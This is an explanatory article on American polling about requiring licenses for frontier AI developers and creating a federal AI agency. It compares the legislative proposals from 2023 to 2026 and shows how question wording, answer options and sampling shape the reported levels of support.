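# Public polling on licensing AI developers and creating a federal AI agency

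## What an AI license and an AI agency would be

Since 2023, polling organizations in the United States have asked the public about two ways of governing artificial intelligence. One is a government license that a company would need before building or releasing one of the most powerful AI models. The other is a new federal agency whose main job would be to oversee AI. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted neither. People still regularly cite poll results about both when arguing over AI policy, usually as a single percentage, which is hard to judge without knowing what the policy would do.

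The models at issue are general-purpose systems like those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People in the field call the most capable ones at any given time "advanced" or "frontier" models. A company trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusting the network's numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The company then releases the model to customers or the public. Licensing proposals would require a license to train a model, to release it, or both.

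### Licenses and weaker measures

A license to train would require a company to get government permission before starting a large training run. A license to release would let the company train any model without permission, but require permission before anyone outside the company could use the model. The government could refuse or later revoke either license.

An AI license would follow the familiar pattern of drug regulation. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. Before selling the drug, the company must win the FDA's approval by supplying evidence that the drug is safe and works. The FDA can refuse approval, or withdraw it later if new harms come to light. Training an AI system would roughly correspond to the drug trial, and releasing it would correspond to the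 sale.

A drug trial tests a specific dose against a named disease, but a general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of uses, and experts disagree about which tests would show that it is safe. A license to train has to rely on a proxy for danger, usually the amount of computing power the company plans to use, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A license to release allows the finished model to be tested, but it comes late if thieves have already copied the weights or the company's own staff are already using a dangerous model internally. If the company publishes the weights, withdrawing the license later does not recover the copies people have downloaded.

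Several weaker measures can pass for licensing in a headline:

- Registration obliges a company to tell the government who it is and perhaps what it is building. Drug factories register with the FDA every year as well, and that does not amount to approval of anything they make.
- A testing requirement obliges the company to run certain tests or let someone else run them. A bad result need not stop the release.
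- In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company follows its rules, which are often rules that the company wrote for itself.
- In a pre-release review, government officials examine the model before the public gets it. This works as a license only if the company must hold the model back until officials approve. Where the review is voluntary, the company can skip it.

A new federal AI agency would be a separate government body with AI oversight as its main task. Giving the Commerce Department new AI duties would not count. Congress could require licenses without creating an agency, since an existing department could run the licensing system. It could also create an agency that writes rules, investigates and fines companies but does not license anyone. So a poll respondent who favors an agency does not necessarily favor licensing.

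### Where the proposals came from

The ideas of an AI license and an AI agency reached a wide audience together on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He said Congress should form a new agency to license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and revoke licenses when necessary. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified at the same hearing, also wanted a new agency, along with a safety review before wide release, similar to the FDA's. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, preferred to have existing regulators oversee particular uses of AI. Critics outside the hearing suspected that licensing would mostly protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Altman's position later changed, and in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring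 government approval for releases would be disastrous for America's lead.

Two days after the 2023 hearing, Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, reintroduced his 2022 Digital Platform Commission Act, revised to cover AI. The bill would have created a five-member federal commission with power to write rules for digital platforms and to investigate and penalize them. The largest platforms would have faced stricter duties. This new agency would have covered much more than AI, and the bill would not have required a license to train or release a model.

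The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, came closer to Altman's plan in September 2023. Their framework, a one-page outline and not yet a bill, called for a new independent oversight body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have had to test models before deployment and report incidents, among other duties. Much of the early polling appeared while this outline was the best-known proposal in Washington. Later in the same two-year Congress, other senators introduced a bill to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, which would have covered frontier models as well as certain computer chips and cloud computing. None of these plans became law.

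### What exists now

Federal agencies already police AI within their own fields. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission can pursue an employer whose hiring software discriminates. Most of this work begins after someone has complained or been harmed. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a partial exception, since the makers of many AI-based medical devices need its clearance before they can sell them. That clearance is a kind of license, but it covers only the medical product and not the general-purpose model underneath, which needs no permission.

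The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, is the closest thing the United States has to a federal AI overseer. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Its staff work on standards and test models under voluntary agreements with developers. They cannot block a release or compel a company to hand over a model.

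California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government by enacting laws on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They require developers to disclose and plan, whereas a license would require them to get permission.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to AI models, without creating a license or a new agency. Under the order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such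 a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Tech Policy Press) reports that some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI". Under section 3(c) of the final order, however, the scheme does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", though Congress could still pass one. The order also has the Treasury and other departments form a clearinghouse to coordinate the finding and patching of software flaws, but the clearinghouse has no authority over model releases.

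Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would apply to developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These companies would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to third-party audits, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Trahan's office. The draft would also write CAISI, an existing office, into law, but its guidelines and standards would stay voluntary, according to the congresswoman's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. Again, the draft would create neither a license for developers nor a new agency. A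 narrower Obernolte bill on CAISI alone cleared the House Science Committee later in June, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it under the Secretary of Commerce, according to the text from the House Science Committee (2026).

The FRONTIER Act is harder to classify. Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with Trahan among five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors drew the stand-alone bill from the June draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) noted in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The word "license" appears in it many times, so someone searching the text could easily conclude that it licenses AI developers.

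A "very large" developer is one with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each of these companies must hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether it keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The verification organization needs a government license, rather than the developer, and can lose it if, for example, the organization stops being independent of the AI industry.

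Section 4(k) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires large developers themselves to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, which the bill defines as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee. Although this requirement resembles a license, the statement lists the company's names, offices, major owners and contact people, and nothing about how the model behaves. Section 4(k) also doesn't empower officials to reject a statement because they think a model is dangerous. The fine for operating without a current statement is $10,000 a day, while the fine for breaking the bill's transparency rules is up to $1 million a day.

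The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend the development, release or internal use of a model under section 8 after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Trahan's office. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas under a licensing system the company has to make its case first and wait until it succeeds.

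It is less clear whether the bill creates an agency. It would establish an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could write rules, keep the register and license the assessors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the office to a single line in the definitions section. The office is better described as a new part of an existing department, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the officer and the bill sets out no separate organization. One objection is that the FDA also sits inside a larger department. On this reading, the FRONTIER Act contains no developer license and no new agency, though it comes closer to creating an agency than the June order or draft did.

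Blumenthal and Hawley introduced their own bill, S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. In September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it and arguing that industry-led evaluations were not enough, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before deploying an advanced model, but their models would not have to pass. By the definitions above, the bill therefore creates neither a license nor a new agency, although its sponsors had asked for both in 2023.

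By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). By the end of the month, bipartisan AI safety talks in the Senate had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and the debate turned to who in Congress should handle AI. On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the rivals for Senate majority leader. He also suggested considering a ban on "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI systems advance themselves without human direction (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen responded with a plan for a joint committee of both parties, a stronger role for existing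 committees and mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) described Senate Democrats as debating how to set up guardrails quickly.

A congressional committee holds hearings and drafts laws, but it is not an agency and cannot grant or refuse a license. Neither senator's plan, as it stood in November, therefore included licensing or an agency. A poll showing support for an AI agency is poor evidence of public support for a select committee or for most of the bills now before Congress.

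### Terms for reading a poll

Pollsters question a sample of a few hundred or a few thousand people who represent a larger population, such as American adults or registered voters. The topline is the result for the whole sample, before anyone splits it by party or age. When a headline gives the percentage of Americans who want a policy, that number is nearly always a topline.

Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. A probability sample is drawn at random, often from a list of home addresses, so that every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys. The pollster picks respondents from the pool and then weights their answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. Opt-in polls are cheaper and faster,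 but their accuracy depends on whether, after weighting, the people who join panels think like those who don't.

The margin of error expresses how far chance in sampling could push a result from the true figure. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95 percent confidence, it is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of people who replied. With 1,000 respondents and a share near 50 percent this comes to about 3 percentage points, so a topline of 52 percent is compatible with true support anywhere from 49 to 55. Among 300 Republicans in the same poll the margin is nearly 6 points. Comparing two separate polls of 1,000 people, a change of less than about 4 points could be chance alone. Weighting widens all these margins. For opt-in panels the figure rests on an extra assumption, that the weighted panel behaves like a random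 sample, and no margin of error covers the effect of a slanted question.

The form of the question also affects the result. A support-or-oppose question asks about one policy, and some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, which can inflate support. A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two policies. They can't simply agree, but the result then depends on the alternative offered. An AI agency will probably do better against "no new rules" than against "more power for the FTC".

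## Polls on requiring a license or government approval for advanced models

Very few polls have asked Americans whether AI developers should need a license. Two polls from 2023 used the word, but both combined licensing with something else in the same question. Two later polls described a government veto over model releases without calling it a license. Far more have asked about testing or review, which officials can carry out without the power to block a release.

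Academic research has not filled the gap. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) point out in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* that most earlier studies measured general attitudes to AI's risks and benefits instead of choices between concrete rules. In their own experiment, run in December 2025, about 14,000 people in seven countries chose between hypothetical proposals that differed in whether they favored safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, but the proposals did not specify whether safety would involve a license.

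The polls can be sorted by the power a policy would give the government: to collect reports and read safety plans, to test a model or make the company test it, or to refuse to allow a model. Only the last amounts to licensing. A Massachusetts poll from July 2026 mostly concerns the first. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026) reports that voters generally supported nine regulatory steps, including a duty to report urgent safety problems within 24 hours, yearly updates to safety plans and penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These powers would let a state learn of a problem and fine the company, but not keep the model off the market.

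### Questions that mention a license

Much of this polling comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that advocates government regulation of advanced AI. YouGov conducted AIPI's first survey on July 18–21, 2023, among 1,001 voters. According to AIPI's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes, international standards*, 64 percent supported and 13 percent opposed a policy that would require a license for any organization producing advanced AI models, safety evaluations of all advanced models, and audits of all models by independent experts. Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a similar set of measures two months earlier.

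Respondents had to give one answer to all three parts, so someone who wanted audits but distrusted licenses could not say so. Support for a license alone could be well above or below 64 percent.

The same poll found 65 percent in favor of requiring advanced models to demonstrate that they are safe before release, with 11 percent opposed. The two results are almost identical, so the word "license" does not seem to have put many people off. But the AI Policy Institute's description of the second policy leaves open who would judge the demonstration. The policy would be a license to release if a government office did, but closer to a duty to publish test results if the company did.

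In a 2023 Ipsos poll, a higher share, 74 percent, favored "requiring AI developers to obtain licenses or certification", as quoted in Voice of the People's *Current Polling on the Government's Role in Regulating AI*. Voice of the People, which compiles polls on policy questions, summarizes the result as support for "a licensing process for AI developers". That summary omits certification, which can come from a private standards body, and a company without a certificate may still be free to sell its product. The question also covered AI developers in general, while licensing proposals usually apply only to the few that build the most capable models.

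The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have made a better test, because it was a real proposal that tied licenses to particular kinds of work. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute on September 2–6, 2023, but the senators did not publish their outline until September 8, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). The survey results, released as *Poll shows voters oppose open sourcing AI models*, cover other matters, such as whether companies should be liable for harm their technology causes. Pollsters do not seem to have asked about the framework afterwards.

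In Britain, YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults online for the campaign group ControlAI on January 16–17, 2025. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 71 percent supported licensing and 82 percent supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Safety Institute. The 11-point gap may mean that some people want officials to examine models but not to hold a veto. This is only weak evidence, because the poll comes from another country and from a group that wants licensing, and ControlAI's summary gives the percentages without the questions.

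An earlier survey, commissioned in 2023 by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, covered testing but not licensing or government approval. Most respondents in each of the nine countries surveyed, including the United States, agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure it is safe. Agreement ranged from 59 percent in Japan to 76 percent in Britain and Singapore.

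### Release only with a government board's approval

The best American evidence on licensing comes from a poll question that does not use the word "licensing". On January 19–21, 2025, AIPI surveyed 1,228 people online and asked them to choose between pairs of approaches to regulation. One approach, "safety mandates", would require companies to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models. Companies could release a model only once "a government oversight board certifies they have properly accounted for extreme risks", such as bioweapons and cyberattacks.

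The safety mandates in the AI Policy Institute's poll would effectively require a license to release a model, since the board that certifies models could also refuse to certify them. According to *AIPI Toplines* (2025), 73 percent of respondents preferred safety mandates to no regulation, 7 percent preferred no regulation, and 20 percent were unsure. Respondents also preferred the mandates to a temporary ban on building larger systems, by 58 percent to 20. Transformer, the news outlet that commissioned the poll, accurately described the policy as "pre-deployment approval" in *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*.

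The 73 percent figure should be interpreted with care because the alternative was a system with no rules for developers, in which only users would answer for illegal activity. Respondents could not choose mandatory standards without a board that approves releases, though that is an ordinary way to regulate an industry. Some of the 73 percent presumably wanted the board, but others may have accepted it only to get the standards.

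The AI Policy Institute had described the same kind of board to 1,481 voters on June 1–5, 2024, as one of four approaches. Its *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reported 80 percent support for the board and 24 percent for letting companies regulate themselves. These figures add up to 104 percent, so they cannot both be shares of one exclusive choice, although the institute wrote that the question forced voters to choose. The institute may have compared the approaches in pairs, as it did the following January. The January 2025 figure is safer to quote because the question and the alternatives are clear.

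In October 2023 the AI Policy Institute and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, polled 1,105 Californians about a state bill. Seventy-four percent wanted to require AI companies to "test and certify" powerful models and 7 percent were opposed, according to the institute's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*. This wording is much weaker than a requirement for government approval, because a company could run its own tests and sign its own certificate.

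In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll asked about having a federal agency regulate the use of AI. The question, which Stein-Perlman (2023) quotes in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, used the word "approval" only to describe what the FDA does with drugs and medical devices, so it did not measure support for requiring government approval of AI models.

### AIPI's June 2026 survey

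The most detailed recent questions come from a survey the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) ran on June 10–11, 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order setting up voluntary government access to advanced models. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that AIPI questioned 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels supplied by Cint Exchange. AIPI weighted the answers by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The stated margin of error is 4.2 points. Many of the policy questions were forced choices. Others gave an argument for each side and then asked for support or opposition, and three asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, without giving arguments.

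The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports a later poll that again compared regulation with no regulation and with a ban. The regulated option, now called "regulatory guardrails", no longer included a certification board. It only required companies to adopt safety measures and security standards and to build in protections against extreme risks. Respondents preferred it to no regulation by 78 percent to 8 and to a ban by 66 percent to 21.

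Mandatory standards therefore received at least as much support without the board as with it. These results don't establish that the board reduced support in 2025, because seventeen months of AI news separated the two surveys, the later one covered only likely voters, and its wording also mentioned AI that evades human control. A pollster could test the board's effect by giving the two versions to random halves of one sample.

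The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports 81 percent support for guardrails in January and February 2026, both in toss-up House districts and in states with competitive Senate races. This is higher than the 73 percent from 2025, but the wording changed, and the newer figures do not measure support for government approval of releases.

The June survey also had six questions on testing or reviewing models before release. In the table, the first number in each pair is the share who supported testing or review, and the second is the share who opposed it or chose the alternative. The rest were unsure.

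| Policy | Format | All likely voters | Ages 18–34 | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts test advanced models for national security risks | Support or oppose | 59–23 | 51–26 | Test, in cooperation with companies |
| A formal safety review before release | Support or oppose | 65–19 | 44–35 | Test |
| Required government review, against voluntary review | Forced choice | 65–22 | 50–28 | Test, whether or not the company agrees |
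| A formal review before wide release, introduced by a comparison with new drugs, against light-touch oversight | Forced choice | 68–20 | 53–30 | Test |
| More active government review, against a focus on helping companies develop AI quickly | Forced choice | 69–19 | 55–28 | Test |
| Companies must run safety tests before release | Support or oppose | 71–13 | 46–32 | Make the company test |

None of these policies includes a power to hold back a model that does badly. The question on formal review comes closest, because it included the opponents' argument that review could hand officials "too much control over which AI products reach the public". Respondents who accepted that argument might have assumed that officials would have a veto, and 65 percent of the sample still supported review. But the policy itself was only a "formal safety review".

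That question was also out of date. It described White House officials as considering an executive order on formal review, but Trump had signed the voluntary version eight days before the survey began.

The choice between required and voluntary review fits the current debate better. Under the voluntary option, which is roughly the arrangement in the order, companies could let the government test their most advanced models before release but would not have to. Under the other option, they would have to submit these models for a government safety review before releasing them. Likely voters chose required review by 65 percent to 22, which is good evidence that they prefer it to the present scheme. The result doesn't show what they would want to happen after a bad review.

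Support did not fall as the measures became stricter. The testing that federal experts were already doing with companies got the lowest support, 59 percent, while a law forcing companies to run safety tests got the highest, 71 percent. People may prefer putting duties on companies to having government examiners inside them. The wording may also have mattered, since the proposed law came with a promise to stop bad actors from weaponizing AI. Or many respondents may have liked the general idea of safety checks and paid little attention to who would do them. If so, their answers are weak evidence of how they would react to a government veto.

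The six results are not fully independent, because practically the same people answered all six questions. The methodology section of the AI Policy Institute's report mentions experiments that gave different questions to different parts of the sample, but the institute's crosstabs show 1,006 or 1,007 respondents for each of these six. If the panel attracts people who are unusually worried about AI, all six figures will be too high. Two further questions, on who should set safety standards and on putting the federal testing office into law, did not involve licensing either.

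Younger voters were less supportive of review. Among those aged 18 to 34, 50 percent preferred required review, compared with 74 percent of those 65 and over. The youngest group still preferred required review to voluntary review by a clear margin. It also favored formal review by 44 percent to 35, but the group had 215 people, so that lead could be due to chance. The poll therefore doesn't establish that every age group wants formal review.

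### How support for review turns into support for licensing

The 68 percent result is the easiest to mistake for support for licensing. Respondents read that some officials feared red tape and that others thought advanced models might need a safety review like the one for new drugs. They then chose whether the government should rely mostly on companies to test their own models and step in mainly after problems occur, or create a formal review process for the most advanced models "before they can be widely released".

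A USA TODAY story reported this as 68 percent of respondents supporting a formal review process, and as bipartisan support for tighter regulation. The version reprinted in the Miami Herald, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, leaves out both the light-touch alternative and the comparison with drugs. These omissions alone are not very misleading, because the story quotes the review option correctly and the plain support-or-oppose question got a similar 65 percent. But a reader who looks up the original question and sees the reference to new drugs could easily conclude that two-thirds of voters want AI models licensed the way the FDA licenses drugs.

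The 68 percent may want officials to have a veto, but they did not choose one. Suppose Congress required companies to submit each advanced model for 30 days of government testing, had officials publish the findings, and then let the companies release the model regardless of the results. This would be a required formal review before release, and a voter could be entirely satisfied with it while still objecting to a government veto. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill is similar, since it requires testing but does not require models to pass. The poll result is at least as good evidence of support for their bill as for a license.

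Many people probably take "safety review" to include the power to refuse approval, as it does for drugs. The January 2025 poll also suggests that most people will accept a government veto when the only other choice is no regulation. Advocates of licensing would do better to cite that poll, along with the alternative it offered, than to rely on what respondents in June 2026 might have had in mind.

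### Training and release

Nearly all of these questions are about releasing models. AIPI's 2023 license question could be about training, because it covered organizations "producing" advanced models, but AIPI did not tell respondents whether a company would need the license before training a model or only before releasing it.

In an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,222 respondents on December 13, 2023, 75 percent thought the government should restrict what private companies can do when training AI models (*Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*). Such a restriction could be a license, but it could equally be a privacy rule about training data. The same survey found 64 percent in favor of, and 16 percent against, letting the government shut down the riskiest AI research in an emergency. This is a power to stop work, like the suspension orders in the FRONTIER Act, and would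 not require companies to get permission to begin.

AIPI has also polled a ban on building more powerful systems until research shows they would be safe. Such a ban is stricter than a license to train, because a company cannot apply for an exception. In June 2026, respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 66 percent to 21. Because support for the ban depended so much on the alternative offered, neither figure can be taken as support for licensing.

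In the same survey, 82 percent of respondents agreed that companies should not build AI systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them. The AI Policy Institute asked respondents to agree or disagree with this statement and gave no opposing argument. It also did not specify who would decide whether a company had shown enough control, which would be a licensing office's job.

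These results show a good deal of support for limits on building powerful AI, but none of them measures support for a system in which a regulator decides which companies may start a large training run. The policy described in the 2024 and 2025 certification questions would allow a company to train a dangerous model and use it internally, as long as the company did not release it.

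## Polls on creating a federal AI agency, and how wording changes the result

Pollsters have asked about a federal AI agency more directly than about licenses. In national polls since January 2023, support for one has ranged from 55 to 80 percent. Opinion has shifted somewhat, but the questions also varied widely. Even two polls with almost the same question, taken less than three months apart, differed by 15 points.

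Four of the polls date from 2023. Monmouth University asked its question by telephone in January. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, asked a very similar one online in April for the think tank Rethink Priorities. In July YouGov asked about an agency in the same AI Policy Institute survey that covered licenses, and Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported the result. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) reports a September poll by the survey firm SSRS.

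The most recent polls are from 2026. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which first asked about an agency in 2024, surveyed adults nationally in February and in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts over the summer. The program's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers both rounds. In September, the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, a monthly online poll of registered voters, asked about a "bipartisan" agency, according to the release on HarrisX's *Our Partnerships* page.

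In the table, quotation marks show the pollster's exact words and the rest is paraphrase. All figures are percentages. The last column leaves out people who took neither side. A dash means the pollster's release didn't include that figure.

| Poll | Dates and sample | What respondents judged | Support | Oppose | Neither | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University | January 26–30, 2023; 805 adults | "having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence", in a way "similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices" | 55 | 41 | 4 | 57 |
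| Elsey and Moss | April 14, 2023; 2,444 adults | A federal agency regulating AI much as the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices | 70 | 21 | 9 | 77 |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, via Axios | July 18–21, 2023; 1,001 voters | A federal agency regulating AI | 56 | 14 | 30 | 80 |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | September 8–11, 2023; 1,006 adults | "having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence, also known as AI" | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62 |
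| Program for Public Consultation, national | February 11–26, 2026; 2,509 adults | A new federal agency that would watch AI programs, "try to anticipate potential problems", set out best practices, recommend policies and "enforce regulation" | 80 | – | – | – |
| Program for Public Consultation, states and districts | May 27–June 25, 2026; 19,564 adults | The same | 75 to 83, depending on the place | – | – | – |
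| Harvard CAPS/Harris, via HarrisX | September 26–28, 2026; 2,200 registered voters | Creating a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI | 74 | – | – | – |

### How "not sure" affects the result

Monmouth's 55 percent and the AI Policy Institute's 56 percent look like the same result. But 41 percent of Monmouth's respondents opposed an agency, compared with only 14 percent of the institute's. Dividing support by the total who took a side gives

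$$\frac{55}{55+41}\approx 57\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{56}{56+14}=80\%$$

Among people who took a side, supporters of the agency outnumbered opponents narrowly in one poll and by four to one in the other. An advocate could quote 56 to 14 and an opponent 55 to 41, and both would be accurate.

Part of the difference comes from the answer options. Monmouth's interviewers asked people whether they favored or opposed the idea and recorded "don't know" only when someone volunteered it, which 4 percent did. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 30 percent took neither side. Axios did not report how those people answered, but most were probably unsure.

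Nobody knows how the 30 percent who answered "not sure" in the institute's poll would have answered Monmouth's. If they had split evenly, the institute's result would have been 71 percent in favor and 29 percent opposed. It would have matched Monmouth's 57 percent support only if about 29 of those 30 points had gone to the opposition. That seems unlikely, so the "not sure" option probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The polls were also six months apart, one sampled adults and the other voters, and only Monmouth mentioned the FDA.

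Of the four polls from 2023, the two that offered only "support" and "oppose" found 41 and 38 percent opposed, compared with 21 and 14 percent in the two where more people took neither side. Support was no lower in the second pair (70 and 56 percent) than in the first (55 and 62). Many people who say "oppose" when they have only two choices may merely be uneasy about an unfamiliar idea, and might say "not sure" if they could. But the polls differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

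The same AI Policy Institute survey allows a cleaner comparison because the same people answered each question. Support was 56 percent for an agency and 64 percent for the package of licenses, evaluations and audits, while opposition was nearly equal, at 14 and 13 percent. The agency had less support mainly because more people took neither side.

A middle option has a similar effect to "not sure". In April 2025 the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked whether the government should strictly regulate AI. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence*, 58 percent agreed, 17 percent disagreed and 24 percent chose "neither agree nor disagree". Excluding the last group raises support from 58 to 77 percent.

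A 2025 survey by the Program for Public Consultation gives an idea of how lukewarm people answer when they have no middle option. It asked 1,202 adults about a plan to test AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. They first rated the plan from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Seventy percent rated it above 5, 15 percent gave it exactly 5, and 15 percent rated it lower. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the program's report, shows that when they then had to favor or oppose the plan, 79 percent favored it, 20 percent opposed it, and almost everyone answered.

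People who rated the plan 5 split roughly nine to five in favor, assuming everyone above 5 favored it and everyone below 5 opposed it. Those in favor count as much toward the 79 percent as people who gave the plan a 10. The Program's 80 percent for an AI agency probably includes some similarly weak support, but how much is unknown.

The Program's 80 percent is a share of everyone it surveyed, but the AI Policy Institute's 80 percent is a share of the 70 percent who took a side, so reporting it as 80 percent of voters would be wrong.

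### The comparison with the FDA

Comparing AI regulation with drug regulation could raise or lower support for an AI agency. It gives people a familiar example of an agency that protects them, but it could put off anyone who thinks the FDA is slow or overbearing.

The Monmouth and Vanderbilt polls come closest to testing whether comparing a federal AI agency to the FDA changes support for it. Both used the same ten words to describe a federal agency regulating AI, but only Monmouth added the comparison. Among people who took a side, support was 57 percent with the comparison and 62 percent without it. The margins of error are 5.7 points for Monmouth and 3.5 for Vanderbilt, so chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 7 points. The polls were also more than seven months apart. They are therefore not good evidence that the comparison matters.

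Monmouth's margin of error is wide for 805 interviews because it accounts for the sample design, which makes the poll about as precise as a simple random sample of 300 people. True support could have been as low as 49 percent, so the poll alone does not quite establish that most Americans wanted an agency. But the 14-point lead of support over opposition is too large to attribute to chance.

Elsey and Moss's April 2023 poll also compared the proposed agency to the FDA, and it found 70 percent support, or 77 percent among those who took a side. The second figure is 20 points above Monmouth's equivalent, far more than chance would explain. This makes it even less likely that the FDA comparison accounts for the lower support in Monmouth's poll.

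Events may account for some of it. OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, and later that month more than a thousand technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause on training more powerful systems. Another question in the April survey was about such a pause and mentioned the letter. If respondents saw that question first, an agency might have looked like a moderate alternative.

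The two polls also reached people differently. Monmouth's interviewers telephoned a probability sample, while Elsey and Moss used Prolific, an opt-in panel whose members may be more likely than other people to support an agency, even after statistical adjustment.

Greater fear of AI doesn't explain why the April survey found more support for an agency. Elsey and Moss estimated that 48 percent of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 9 percent in Monmouth's poll, though Monmouth offered fewer answers and described AI as computers able to "think for themselves". Within the April survey, people who expected more good than harm were more likely to reject FDA-style regulation, so a more optimistic sample should have produced less support for an agency.

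Elsey and Moss called their results preliminary and warned that questions on such an unfamiliar subject might pick up "pseudo-opinions", which people form only because they are asked. If so, small differences in format or in the preceding questions could easily shift the result.

The results by age also call for caution. In Monmouth's poll, 76 percent of adults under 35 favored an agency, compared with just under half of older adults. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, voters under 35 were much less supportive of government review of new models than the oldest voters were. Young people may have changed their minds, or they may prefer an agency to pre-release review. But each poll included only a couple of hundred people under 35, and Monmouth sampled adults while the AI Policy Institute sampled likely voters.

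### What the agency would do

The 2023 questions gave few details about what the agency would do. The Program for Public Consultation instead listed four tasks: monitoring AI programs and trying to anticipate problems, defining best practices, making policy recommendations and enforcing regulation.

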